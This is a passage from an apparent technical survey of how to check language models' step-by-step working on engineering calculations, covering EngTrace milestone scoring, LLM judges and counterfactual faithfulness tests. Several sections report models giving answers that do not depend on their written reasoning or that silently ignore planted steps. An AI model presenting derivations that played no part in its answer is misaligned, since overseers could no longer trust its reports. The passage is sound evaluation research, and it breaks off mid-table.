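Each puzzle lists facts and rules about one or two people, such as "if anyone is a mammal, then they are not a bird", but with random five-letter strings in place of the meaningful words. The puzzle then gives four statements, and the model has to find the only one that follows from the facts and rules. To make a puzzle, the software starts from four conclusions and works backwards to the facts and rules that would prove each one. It then breaks three of the proofs by deleting or altering a fact or rule.

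For the audit, Wang and colleagues gave the trained model 500 new puzzles and sampled four responses to each. The final answer was correct in 1,768 of the 2,000 responses. A program extracted every plain assertion of the form "Alice is abcde" from those responses, skipping hypothetical ones with words like "suppose". A theorem prover then tested whether each assertion followed from the puzzle's facts and rules. Of roughly 89,000 assertions, 94.6% did. In 89.4% of the responses, the assertions before the final answer were enough to prove it. Wang and colleagues consider this figure conservative, because their test rejects valid arguments by elimination and arguments that skip a step.

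This is good evidence that training on outcomes alone can produce mostly valid working. The contrast with ProcessBench is smaller than it looks, though, because Zheng and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if it had even one bad step, while the 94.6% is a share of assertions. With about 50 assertions per response, a correct answer has nearly three unsupported ones on average. Wang and colleagues call their test a "proof-faithfulness audit", but it measures whether the assertions are valid and sufficient to prove the answer. They did not edit any step to see whether the answer would change, so the audit doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on the steps it wrote.

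The result may also not carry over to engineering. The software gives each candidate conclusion only one possible derivation and draws new names and nonsense words for every puzzle, so the model cannot get the answer from memory or general knowledge. Careful deduction is therefore almost the only way to earn the reward reliably. In a beam problem, the model may have memorized the answer, and a range of wrong bending moments would still lead to the right section. The puzzles also supply every premise, whereas an engineer has to decide whether the ends of a beam are free to rotate, which formula applies and which column of a table to read. A theorem prover cannot settle those choices from the wording of the brief.

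Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that the type of task matters. They used final-answer rewards to train small models on 40 tasks, including puzzles, algorithms and mathematics. In their main experiments, with Qwen2.5-3B, the written reasoning came to influence the answer less in 19 of the tasks, and in 17 of the tasks it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On a geometry task, training tended to produce concrete intermediate results, such as the slopes and equations of lines, but on a matrix task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where the reasoning ended up with little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, which suggests that it had not needed the written steps.

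The two studies are compatible. Yu and colleagues found reliable improvements in reasoning only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and Wang and colleagues' model gained 56 points in the audited setting, from 34% to 90%. Beam sizing, like the geometry task, has concrete intermediate quantities. But a model that already sizes most standard beams correctly cannot gain 50 points, so these results give little reason to expect that more training on final answers would correct its reasoning.

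## Checking each step against a correct derivation

The model that used wL²/9 would have failed at every span if someone had compared its bending moments with the correct ones. To make that comparison for thousands of responses, an evaluator needs a correct derivation (a gold trace) for each problem, a rule for deciding which quantities in the trace a response has reached, and a way to handle correct solutions that follow different steps. EngTrace, a benchmark of textbook-style engineering problems, has all three, and its developers also measured how often their checks are wrong.

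Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) first published the benchmark as *EngChain*, with 90 problem templates in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. In October 2026 they renamed it EngTrace, added civil and industrial engineering, and replaced most of the scoring method, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

### How EngTrace gets its gold traces

Each of EngTrace's 150 templates is a short Python program that draws random values for a problem, calculates the answer, and prints both the question and a worked solution. Because the program already calculates every intermediate quantity, producing the gold trace for each new question takes no extra work.

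In one civil engineering template, the solver calculates the peak flow of rainwater off a piece of land using Q = CiA/360, where C depends on the type of surface, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and A is the area in hectares. Some instances give the land two uses instead of one, so the solver first has to average their coefficients, weighted by area. In 92 of the templates, the random draw changes the steps like this as well as the numbers.

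A mistake in a template would put wrong reference values into every problem it generates, so a script ran each template with 500 random seeds and recalculated the printed steps. Three language models then reviewed the code and some sample problems. Finally, three human experts per branch of engineering went through that branch's 30 templates, solving one instance of each by hand before they could see its solution.

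Gull and colleagues tested the experts by mixing four faulty templates into each branch's set. In one, a formula for flow in a channel had the exponent 3/4 instead of 2/3, and in another, a printed beam reaction was 4% too high. Every expert rejected all four faulty templates in their branch, for a total of 60 rejections out of 60. Because every planted defect was numerical, this is strong evidence that the experts would notice a wrong number but weaker evidence that they would notice an ambiguous question.

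In the first round, 22 of the 150 real templates also drew a rejection from at least one expert, and the developers kept revising until all three experts approved every template. A majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 templates that had passed the language models' review, so letting the language models certify the answer key would have been a mistake.

### Scoring a response

EngTrace's final-answer check compares the value ŷ in a response with the gold value y. It accepts the answer if, for some permitted unit factor c, such as 1,000 or 60,

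|cŷ − y| ≤ the larger of 0.2% of |y| and one unit in the last printed digit of either number.

A cap stops very coarse answers from passing because of the last-digit allowance. If an answer has several parts and only some are right, the response gets half credit.

The check ignores signs, because sign conventions differ, and ignores the unit written next to the number. It would therefore accept 45 N·m when the correct answer is 45 kN·m, which would be a serious error on a real job. But when Gull and colleagues applied stricter rules for units and signs, along with several other changes, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.008.

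The working gets a separate score. A milestone is a calculated quantity in the gold trace that the question does not already give. Milestone coverage is

m(r) = milestones that response r reaches / milestones in the gold trace.

A program searches the whole response for each milestone value, in any order, with a tolerance of 0.5% and nearly the same unit factors. If it doesn't find a value, an LLM judge (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from Xiaomi) reads the response and labels the milestone "reached", "not needed on this route", or "missing". Only "reached" earns credit, because in a test with 88 false milestones (real values multiplied by 1.37), the judge never labeled any of them "reached" but labeled 22 "not needed".

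An arithmetic check recomputes every printed calculation it can parse and flags any result that is not a correct rounding of the recomputed value. The LLM judge then reviews the remaining steps and labels any that contain a conceptual or calculation error.

These rules are easy to apply by hand to the 6 m beam. Suppose a model returns the following working:

- M = wL²/9 = 10 × 6²/9 = 40 kN·m
- W = 40 kN·m / 150 MPa = 267 cm³, so try the IPE 240 (324.3 cm³)
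- Stress = 40 kN·m / 324.3 cm³ = 132 MPa, below 150 MPa
- Deflection = 20.6 mm, below 30 mm
- Answer: IPE 240

| Milestone | Gold value | Response | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending moment | 45 kN·m | 40 kN·m | No |
| Required modulus | 300 cm³ | 267 cm³ | No |
| Stress in the IPE 240 | 139 MPa | 132 MPa | No |
| Deflection | 20.6 mm | 20.6 mm | Yes |

The final answer is correct, but m(r) is only 1/4. The arithmetic check flags the stress line, because 40 kN·m divided by 324.3 cm³ gives 123 MPa. The first line passes, because 10 × 36/9 is 40. An engineer who looked only at the flag would correct the stress and leave the wrong formula in place. The earliest missed milestone is the bending moment, which is where the error begins.

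A response from the benchmark itself shows how much interpretation even this simple count can need. The question asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K and supplies the formula

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ √(MT) / (σ²Ω),

with a molar mass M of 146.06 g/mol, a molecular diameter σ of 5.128 ångströms and a correction factor Ω of 1.1895. The constant works only with grams and ångströms, and the correct result is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s. Judging by its numbers, Qwen3-235B-2507, an open model from Alibaba, converted the inputs to kilograms and metres. Its last division should then have given about 6.763 × 10¹³, an absurd viscosity, but it printed 6.762 × 10⁻⁵. The arithmetic check flagged that line, and the final answer was wrong.

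The gold trace for this problem has seven milestones. The program found the product MT, and the judge credited σ² and the denominator, so m(r) = 3/7, or 0.43. All three credited quantities were in the units that caused the failure. Two of the four milestones without credit were steps towards Ω, which was already given in the question. The judge ruled that these steps were not needed, but they still counted towards the seven. Without them, the score would have been 3/5.

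### Results for eleven models

Gull and colleagues generated 15 instances of each template and gave all 2,250 problems to 11 models, for a total of 24,750 responses.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Milestone coverage, all responses | Milestone coverage, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.987 | 0.922 | 0.869 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.584 |
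| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 0.969 | 0.892 | 0.689 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0.969 | 0.897 | 0.653 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.596 |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.569 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 (Alibaba) | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.616 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.465 |

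The best models have little room left to improve on these problems, and some of their remaining errors are in how they present the answer. Of the 126 answers from the top five models that the check marked incorrect, 38 were within 0.2% of the right value but did not follow the question's rounding instructions. GLM-5.3 ran out of its output allowance on 99 problems, and it would have ranked first instead of seventh if only responses that stated an answer had counted.

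Responses with wrong final answers still contained about half of the milestones on average. This is not due to chance, because when Gull and colleagues matched the same responses against a different instance of the template, they found only about 13% of the milestones. Coverage can therefore distinguish a derivation that failed at the last step from one that was wrong from the start. It does so less well for Claude Sonnet 5, since more than half of its few wrong responses contained every milestone. This probably happened because the final-answer check is stricter about digits than the milestone match.

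The arithmetic check flagged a step in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. An expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags in a sample, so most of these were real errors. But they can be very small. The check would flag 0.95300 where the correct value is 0.95263, a 0.04% error that would make no difference to most designs. The flag rate also depends on how much arithmetic a model prints, so it is a poor basis for ranking models.

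Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four of the models to identify the cause of the error. The majority verdict was a calculation slip for 87 of them, a wrong formula or principle for 23, and a wrong setup or assumption for 13. *EngChain*, in contrast, had reported that most reasoning failures were conceptual. It tested different models on fewer templates and used an LLM judge to sort the errors, so the experts' reading is the better evidence. Conceptual errors do become more common on harder problems, with wrong formulas accounting for 3% of the experts' verdicts on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones.

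Gull and colleagues conclude that when final-answer accuracy is close to the ceiling, progress is better measured in the derivation. Their comparisons give this only limited support. Final-answer accuracy separated 36 of the 55 pairs of models after a correction for multiple tests. Coverage separated 15, all of them among those 36.

Claude Sonnet 5 is clearly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when only direct matches count, at 0.903 to 0.861. Leaving out the milestones that the judge considered unnecessary makes the two nearly equal, at 0.984 and 0.982. Among the top models, coverage therefore seems mainly to measure how closely a model follows the gold route. It is more useful for finding where a single derivation went wrong.

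### What the checks miss

A response can pass all of EngTrace's checks and still contain wrong steps. To measure how often this happens, Gull and colleagues had 15 experts label every step in 300 responses from five other models. The experts marked 178 incorrect steps in responses whose final answer was correct. The arithmetic check and the LLM judge together found 36% of these steps, and 70% of the steps they flagged were wrong. The arithmetic check alone found 42.7%, but this was measured separately on a later version, so the difference doesn't mean that adding the judge made detection worse.

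Even these figures may be somewhat flattering, because the team used the same 300 responses to choose most of the evaluator's settings.

All but three of the 178 incorrect steps were calculation slips, which suggests that on textbook problems the models seldom reach a correct answer from a wrong principle. This left almost no conceptual errors to test the checks on, so the researchers created some by misstating one rule, criterion or formula in each of 60 sound responses, without changing any digit.

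One of these responses calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the flow area A divided by the wetted perimeter P. The altered step was R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m, which inverts the formula but keeps the numbers from the correct one. The equivalent for the beam would be "M = wL²/9 = 45 kN·m". The deterministic checks, which involve no language model, caught none of the 60 misstatements because every number in these responses was right.

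LLM judges can read the formula, but they did not do much better. The researchers showed four judges every altered step, plus 60 steps with a single wrong digit.

| LLM judge | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

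None of the judges raised a false alarm on the unaltered versions of these steps. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was less reliable on ordinary responses. It flagged 15 steps in the correct answers that the experts had labelled, but only 7 of those steps were wrong.

A misstated rule would mislead anyone who reuses the working, even if the trace had a perfect score. Gull and colleagues accept that only a reader can confirm that a rule is stated correctly.

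A valid alternative method can also lose credit. One problem gives the velocity of a fluid as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y² and asks for its vorticity, a measure of local spin, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The gold trace evaluates two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One response derived the general expression 3x and then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. That solution is correct and arguably neater, but it reached only one of the three milestones. A beam solution that tries the standard sections in order of size would also lose credit, scoring 3/4, because it never calculates the required modulus.

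Experts reviewed a set of "missing" rulings and said that in about a third of them, the response's route did not need the milestone. Leaving unnecessary milestones out of the count would be fairer, but it would mean relying on the same judge that excused a quarter of the false milestones.

### Rubrics and stages

For the many engineering problems that have no template, evaluators usually have a language model grade the working against a list of criteria. Researchers have been interested in grading more than the answer for a few years. In 2024, Syed, Light and colleagues published a transportation engineering benchmark with accuracy, consistency and "reasoning behaviors" in its title.

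Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026), in *TPS-CalcBench*, set 420 calculations on the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, taken from a graduate textbook. A numerical answer gets full marks if it is within 1% of the reference, 0.7 if within 10%, 0.3 if within 50%, and otherwise nothing. Separately, an LLM judge with the reference solution in front of it scores the working from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. The overall score is

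S = 100 × Σ wᵢ(sᵢ/2),

where sᵢ is the score on a dimension and wᵢ is its weight. Choosing the right formula has a weight of 0.20. Identifying the parameters, keeping units consistent and calculating accurately have 0.15 each. Physical plausibility, interpretation of the result and clear presentation have 0.10 each, and justifying assumptions has 0.05.

A single score with these weights can be misleading. A trace that uses the wrong formula but loses no other points scores 80. A trace with correct formulas, numbers and units that states no assumptions, doesn't interpret its result and is badly laid out scores 75. Most engineers would rather have the second. The 13 models' average scores ranged from 12.6 to 87.9, but their scores on the individual dimensions are more informative.

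Zheng and colleagues compared their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with one human expert on 62 responses. Weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 for formula selection and 0.82 for parameters. It was lowest, at 0.68, for physical plausibility, which the judge also scored more leniently than the expert did. In 7 of the 62 responses, their scores differed by two points, the full range of the scale, on at least one dimension. This validation is useful, but with only one expert, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to the expert rather than the judge.

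*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on a benchmark called EngVQA. It has 696 problems with technical diagrams in five subjects, including thermodynamics and the mechanics of materials. The model must write its solution in eight labelled stages, from characterising the problem and reading the diagram to the final answer. A grading system called EngJudge scores each stage with a separate LLM call. Each stage starts with 10 points and loses 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on its severity, and a fundamentally wrong equation reduces the equation stage to zero.

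EngJudge also lowers the score of any stage that builds on a faulty one. If Yₜ is the raw score of a stage and the stages directly before it have final scores Sₚ, then

Sₜ = Yₜ × (average of Sₚ) / 10.

Suppose a model calculates correctly from a wrong equation. If the two stages that feed into the algebra score 0 and 10, the algebra's score drops from 10 to 5. The lower score makes sense for someone who wants to use the calculated value, but it is a questionable measure of whether the step is valid, because the algebra itself contains no error.

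The penalties can also compound. If the eight stages formed a single chain and each had a raw score of 8, the final scores would be 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, averaging about 4.2. EngJudge's stages form a branching graph, so the loss would probably be smaller, but its scores are still not comparable with ordinary exam marks.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored all eight stages in one call, the solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.001 out of 10. With EngJudge's procedure, the same judge gave them 2.869. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the drop to the leniency of one-call judging, and they may well be right. But invalid steps don't account for the whole drop. The average would have been 4.75 without EngJudge's checks on the solution as a whole, which penalise wordiness and unanswered parts as well as impossible results, and 4.12 without its rule about faulty earlier stages.

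The human study does not show which score is more accurate. Nine students each reviewed EngJudge's scores on four questions, and their ratings correlated with those scores at 0.975. However, they could see the scores while rating, which probably biased their ratings towards them. The experts who labelled EngTrace's 300 responses saw only the responses, so their labels were not biased in this way.

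A benchmark can also test steps indirectly, through its choice of problems. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) has three tiers, with 110 questions about the properties of fluids, 101 about single components such as turbines, and 82 about complete cycles. The software library CoolProp supplies the correct values. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall at 94.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 93.1%. From one tier to another, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2.8 percentage points, while a model from MiniMax lost 32.5. If a model can look up steam properties but fails on whole cycles, it probably has trouble combining steps. Scores by tier don't show which step failed in a given solution, or whether the steps behind a correct answer were sound.

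### Choosing how to check the steps

The benchmarks score even a simple numerical error differently. If a question asked for the moment in the 6 m beam and a model answered 40 kN·m instead of 45, EngTrace would give it 0 out of 1, TPS-CalcBench 0.3 out of 1, and EngJudge at most 3 out of 10 for the final-answer stage. None of these scores is wrong, but before a design office adopts a benchmark's scoring, it should decide how large an error it can accept.

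Gold traces are the best choice where the same kind of calculation comes up repeatedly with different numbers, as with floor beams, pipe flows or inventory levels. Experts need time to write and certify a template, but it can then generate any number of problems. The numerical checks take almost no computing power and give the same result every time. However, they check only numbers and favour solutions that follow the trace's route. It may not be possible to write a gold trace for an open-ended design task.

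A stage rubric suits work that has no single derivation, and it can cover things that never appear as a number, such as the assumption that a floor slab restrains the beam. Its scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions, as the difference between 8.0 and 2.9 shows. Asking narrow questions about one stage at a time seems safer than asking for an overall mark, but it takes more LLM calls. EngJudge needs 11 for each solution.

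Whichever criteria the evaluator picks, an LLM judge is poor at detecting errors in reasoning that looks right. Gull and colleagues also tried a panel of judges that voted on steps the software could not match. Except on the weakest model's responses, each judge accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. Removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by no more than 0.006, so favouritism does not explain the missed errors.

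Process reward models, which are trained to score steps, were no better at this. The best one had a precision of 0.246 within correct answers, so about three in four of its flags were false alarms. Most of the ones tested were built for mathematics, which may partly explain their weakness.

All of these methods are measured against the judgement of experts, who are not perfectly consistent either. In the EngTrace study, the experts' agreement (again as a kappa) was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on milestones and 0.781 on individual steps. They disagreed on 255 steps, which needed a second round. The ProcessBench annotators had similar trouble agreeing on solutions to mathematics problems. Whether a step is wrong is sometimes a matter of judgement, especially when the step skips something obvious or rounds too early.

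A sensible way to check routine calculations is to have software match the milestones and recalculate the arithmetic, use an LLM judge for whatever the matching can't settle, and have an engineer read the formulas and assumptions in a sample of the traces. The sample should include responses with perfect scores, because a misstated rule in those would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Valid steps that did not produce the answer

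A trace could still be unfaithful even if an engineer confirms that every step is valid. In the earlier case, a colleague's suggestion fixes the choice of the IPE 240 and a textbook derivation follows. The response reaches all four milestones, contains no arithmetic slips and states the right formulas, so even a perfect judge would find nothing to flag. Each check compares the written steps with physics, mathematics and the gold trace, so the result would be the same whether or not the model used the derivation to reach its answer.

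EngTrace checks only the final response. Ten of the eleven models generated reasoning text before that response, and some providers return the reasoning separately. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the median output was 3,060 tokens and the median amount of reasoning was 2,380, so most of what the model wrote probably went unchecked.

GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.969 when the researchers switched on its reasoning, although the reasoning text itself went unread. The prompt required every model to lay out its response under fixed headings, from the given values to the final answer. A model that has already solved the problem in its reasoning text can fill in those headings afterwards. The response may then repeat the steps that led to the answer, or it may give a tidier derivation that played no part in it. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to change a step and see whether the answer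 changes.

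## Testing whether a step produced the answer

Changing a step and checking whether the answer changes does not reliably show whether the model used that step. The answer may stay the same even if the model used the step, or change even if it did not. Almost all the results so far come from outside engineering, mainly from mathematics problems, fact-checking and computer code.

### Editing one line of the beam calculation

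The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the brief, and save its whole trace and its answer.
2. Choose a line of the trace, for example M = 45 kN·m.
3. Edit or delete that line, and cut off everything after it.
4. Let the model continue from there, and record the new answer.
5. Run the continuation again with the line left as it was.

Cutting off the rest of the trace matters because the next line, W = 300 cm³, would otherwise give the original moment away. The unedited reruns matter because random variation alone may lead a model to name a different section. If the flip rate is the share of answers that change, the useful number is

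excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate on unedited reruns.

A changed answer could also mean the edit merely confused the model. A second measure, the target rate, is the share of edited runs that give the counterfactual target, the answer that would follow if the edited line were true. The same reruns provide its baseline, since a few may hit the target by chance.

In the beam example, the evaluator can change the moment from 45 to 60 kN·m, which should change the answer to the IPE 270. The evaluator can also try 47 kN·m, which should not change the answer, because the required modulus rises only to 313 cm³ and an IPE 240 still provides that. If a model switches to the IPE 270 after the larger edit and keeps the IPE 240 after the smaller one, it very probably used the moment line. If it changes its answer after both, it may be reacting to the edit itself and not to the new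 value.

Suppose an evaluator edits the moment in a model's written reasoning on each of 200 beam problems, by enough to require a different section. The answer changes in 30 problems after the edit and in 4 when the model is rerun without it, so the excess flip rate is 15% − 2% = 13 percentage points. If only 20 of the 30 new answers are the section that follows from the edited moment, the target rate is 20/200, or 10%. The other 10 changes are not evidence that the model used the written moment to size the beam.

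Small tests cannot separate such effects from noise. To distinguish a flip rate p₁ from a noise rate p₂ at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

problems in each arm. For a flip rate of 10% against 2% noise, that is

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0196) / 0.0064 ≈ 135.

The test problems have to differ from one another, because ten runs of the same beam problem give little evidence about other beams. A test on a benchmark with 24 problems, such as PICBench, could reliably detect an effect only if editing the step changed about 30% of the answers.

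### Early answering, planted mistakes and swapped working

Lanham and colleagues tried two versions of this test in 2023, on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the early-answering test, they cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the remaining sentences probably did not produce it. The score is the area over the curve that plots agreement with the full-trace answer against the share of the trace shown, so 0 means the answer never changed.

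The early-answering score was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for easy school science questions. Reading the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three sets with the lowest scores. In the other test, a second model planted a mistake in one sentence and the first model wrote the rest of the trace. Scores on this test ranged from 0.52 for AQuA down to 0.07. They were higher than the early-answering scores on all eight sets, but part of the difference may be noise, because the model wrote a fresh continuation each time.

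A trace can influence the answer without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but LogiQA had the second-highest score on both tests. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They suggest that a model relies more on its trace when it can't do the task without one.

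Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that bypasses it. For the beam, the intermediate variable is the written working. An evaluator could give a model the 6 m brief and working for a 6.5 m beam, where the working leads to an IPE 270. A model that follows the working will name the IPE 270, and one that relies on the brief will name the IPE 240.

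In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this to twelve models. The indirect effect is the drop in accuracy when the model sees the original problem with the working for an altered one. The direct effect is the drop when the problem changes and the working stays the same. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. GPT-4 seems to have relied more on the question than on the working.

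That ranking did not hold on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, where the indirect effect was larger for GPT-4 (40.0 against 15.3). The measure also has a weakness, because a drop in accuracy shows only that the answer became wrong, not that it became the answer the swapped working implies.

### Edits that have only one correct outcome

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, solved that problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the decision. Every edit then has exactly one counterfactual target, as it does for the beam. They tested twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on four tasks:

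- In RiceChem, the model fills in a true-or-false marking scheme for a student's chemistry answer and adds up the score.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and gives a verdict on the claim.
- In TabFact, it writes a database query and then decides whether a table supports a statement.
- In CRUXEval, it tracks the variables in a short Python function line by line and predicts the output.

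The researchers inserted an error that implied a different decision when a model's intermediate steps were correct, and corrected the steps when they were wrong. In both cases, they then asked the model for a new decision. The models always picked the most likely token, which removes most of the random variation.

The table gives averages over the twelve models, calculated from the results that Somov and colleagues list for each one.

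| Task | Decision matches the model's own steps | Decision matches the edited steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The difference between the first and last columns is the share of cases in which the decision agreed with the original steps but not with the edited ones. Someone who read only the original responses would have thought the reasoning in those cases was faithful.

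CRUXEval is the closest of the four to an engineering calculation, because each line computes a value that later lines need. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the highest agreement before the edit (74%) and the lowest after it (17%). Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code compute the output directly from the function and ignore the edited trace. A model could also ignore an edited beam calculation and compute the answer directly from the load and span in the brief.

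Most models followed planted errors more readily than corrections, so an engineer who corrects a wrong bending moment can't assume the model will update the beam size. However, the researchers could only correct steps that a model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder problems, so problem difficulty may explain some or all of the difference.

In a further experiment with eight of the models, an external tool applied the fixed rule. The model only had to pass its intermediate steps to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the decision. In most cases the gap fell below 3 percentage points. The exceptions included Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, two small models that still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on RiceChem.

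Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from models' difficulty in applying the rule. For CRUXEval, they conclude instead that capable models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool blocked this shortcut. Both explanations may be right for different tasks, but the tool experiment can't distinguish between them because it tests whether a model copies the edited steps into a tool call, which is much easier than reasoning from them. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is also uncertain, because the paper gives the original gap for Qwen3-8B as 0.63 in the text and 0.41 in the results table.

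Two attempts to make models follow the edits without a tool had mixed results. The first was to tell Qwen3-8B that someone might have altered the steps and that the steps took priority over everything else. This raised the share of cases that passed both checks from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but lowered it from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. The second was to train the model to prefer responses that follow the edit, which raised the share to 73% on RiceChem and left it almost unchanged on AVeriTeC, at 29%.

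### Planting a whole argument

An evaluator can also insert flawed reasoning from another source instead of editing the model's own steps. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and paper review. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's private reasoning, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue.

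They count a model as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer must agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model explicitly identifies what made it change its mind. Second, the planted argument must change the conclusion of the reasoning, the answer, or both. The score covers only problems on which the planted argument contradicts the model's own conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

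Twelve open reasoning models were unfaithful by this definition in 49.7% of cases. The most common failure was a contradiction after the planted argument, for example when a model accepted the flawed reasoning and then gave the right answer without explaining why. Faithfulness was lowest in code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in law (70%). Han and colleagues think that an error in a tightly constrained problem forces the model to repair it somewhere, often without saying so, whereas a model can continue a legal argument from a doubtful premise. If so, faithfulness in engineering calculations would probably be closer to that in mathematics than in law.

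Neither size nor accuracy was a good guide to a model's faithfulness. Qwen3-32B scored 73% and Qwen3-8B 42%, but gpt-oss-120b scored 28% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 32%. After allowing for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and faithfulness. A design office therefore can't use a model's score on an outcome benchmark to estimate how far its traces account for its answers.

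Training seemed to matter more. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower after reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct final answers, than after training on worked examples alone. MiMo's score fell from 60% to 46%, and Olmo-3's fell from 61% to 51%.

Because o3 wrote the flawed arguments, this benchmark measures how a model handles reasoning it didn't write but that is presented as its own. This is related to, but not quite the same as, whether the model relies on steps it wrote itself. The scores also depend on o3's judgments of what each passage concludes, although these agreed closely with human annotators' (an F1 score of 0.952, where 1 is perfect).

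### Scoring every step

The True-Thinking Score is an attempt to measure the influence of each sentence in a trace. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter a sentence by adding a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to the numbers in it, or delete it if it has none. They then append the words "The final result is" and read off the probability that the model gives its original answer. They do this once with the earlier sentences intact and once with the numbers in those altered too. If s is the original sentence, s′ the altered one, C the earlier sentences and C′ their altered version, the score is

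TTS = ½ |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + ½ |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)|,

where P is the probability of the original answer.

The second term is meant to catch steps that duplicate each other. In a blog post on an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which the answer needs together, from "or" steps, any one of which is enough. Suppose a model's confidence in the IPE 240 is 0.98 with everything intact and 0.97 with only the modulus line altered. That difference of 0.01 suggests the line hardly matters. But if the confidence is 0.70 with only the earlier lines altered and 0.20 with the modulus line altered as well, the line makes a difference of 0.50 when the earlier lines are altered. Its score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26.

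Most sentences scored far lower. On the MATH problems, the share of sentences scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call these sentences decorative. For an older 7-billion-parameter model on a harder set of competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of sentences scored above 0.3. The ranking does seem to indicate which sentences matter to the answer, because deleting the lower-scoring half of a trace preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring sentences quickly reduced it.

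A step can score low without being decorative. The model has to answer immediately after the sentence being tested, so an early step that matters only through later ones can score close to zero. This may partly explain why later sentences scored higher on average. A check also can't raise the model's confidence if the model is already certain of its answer, however carefully it reads the check.

Deleting sentences is cheaper and needs no access to probabilities. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, removed one sentence at a time from the visible working of ten recent models, then showed each sentence alone, then shuffled them. A trace with n sentences takes 2n + 3 queries, which they put at $1–2 for each model and task. Their results for the GSM8K mathematics problems were:

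| Model | Answer changes when one sentence is missing | One sentence alone gives the same answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
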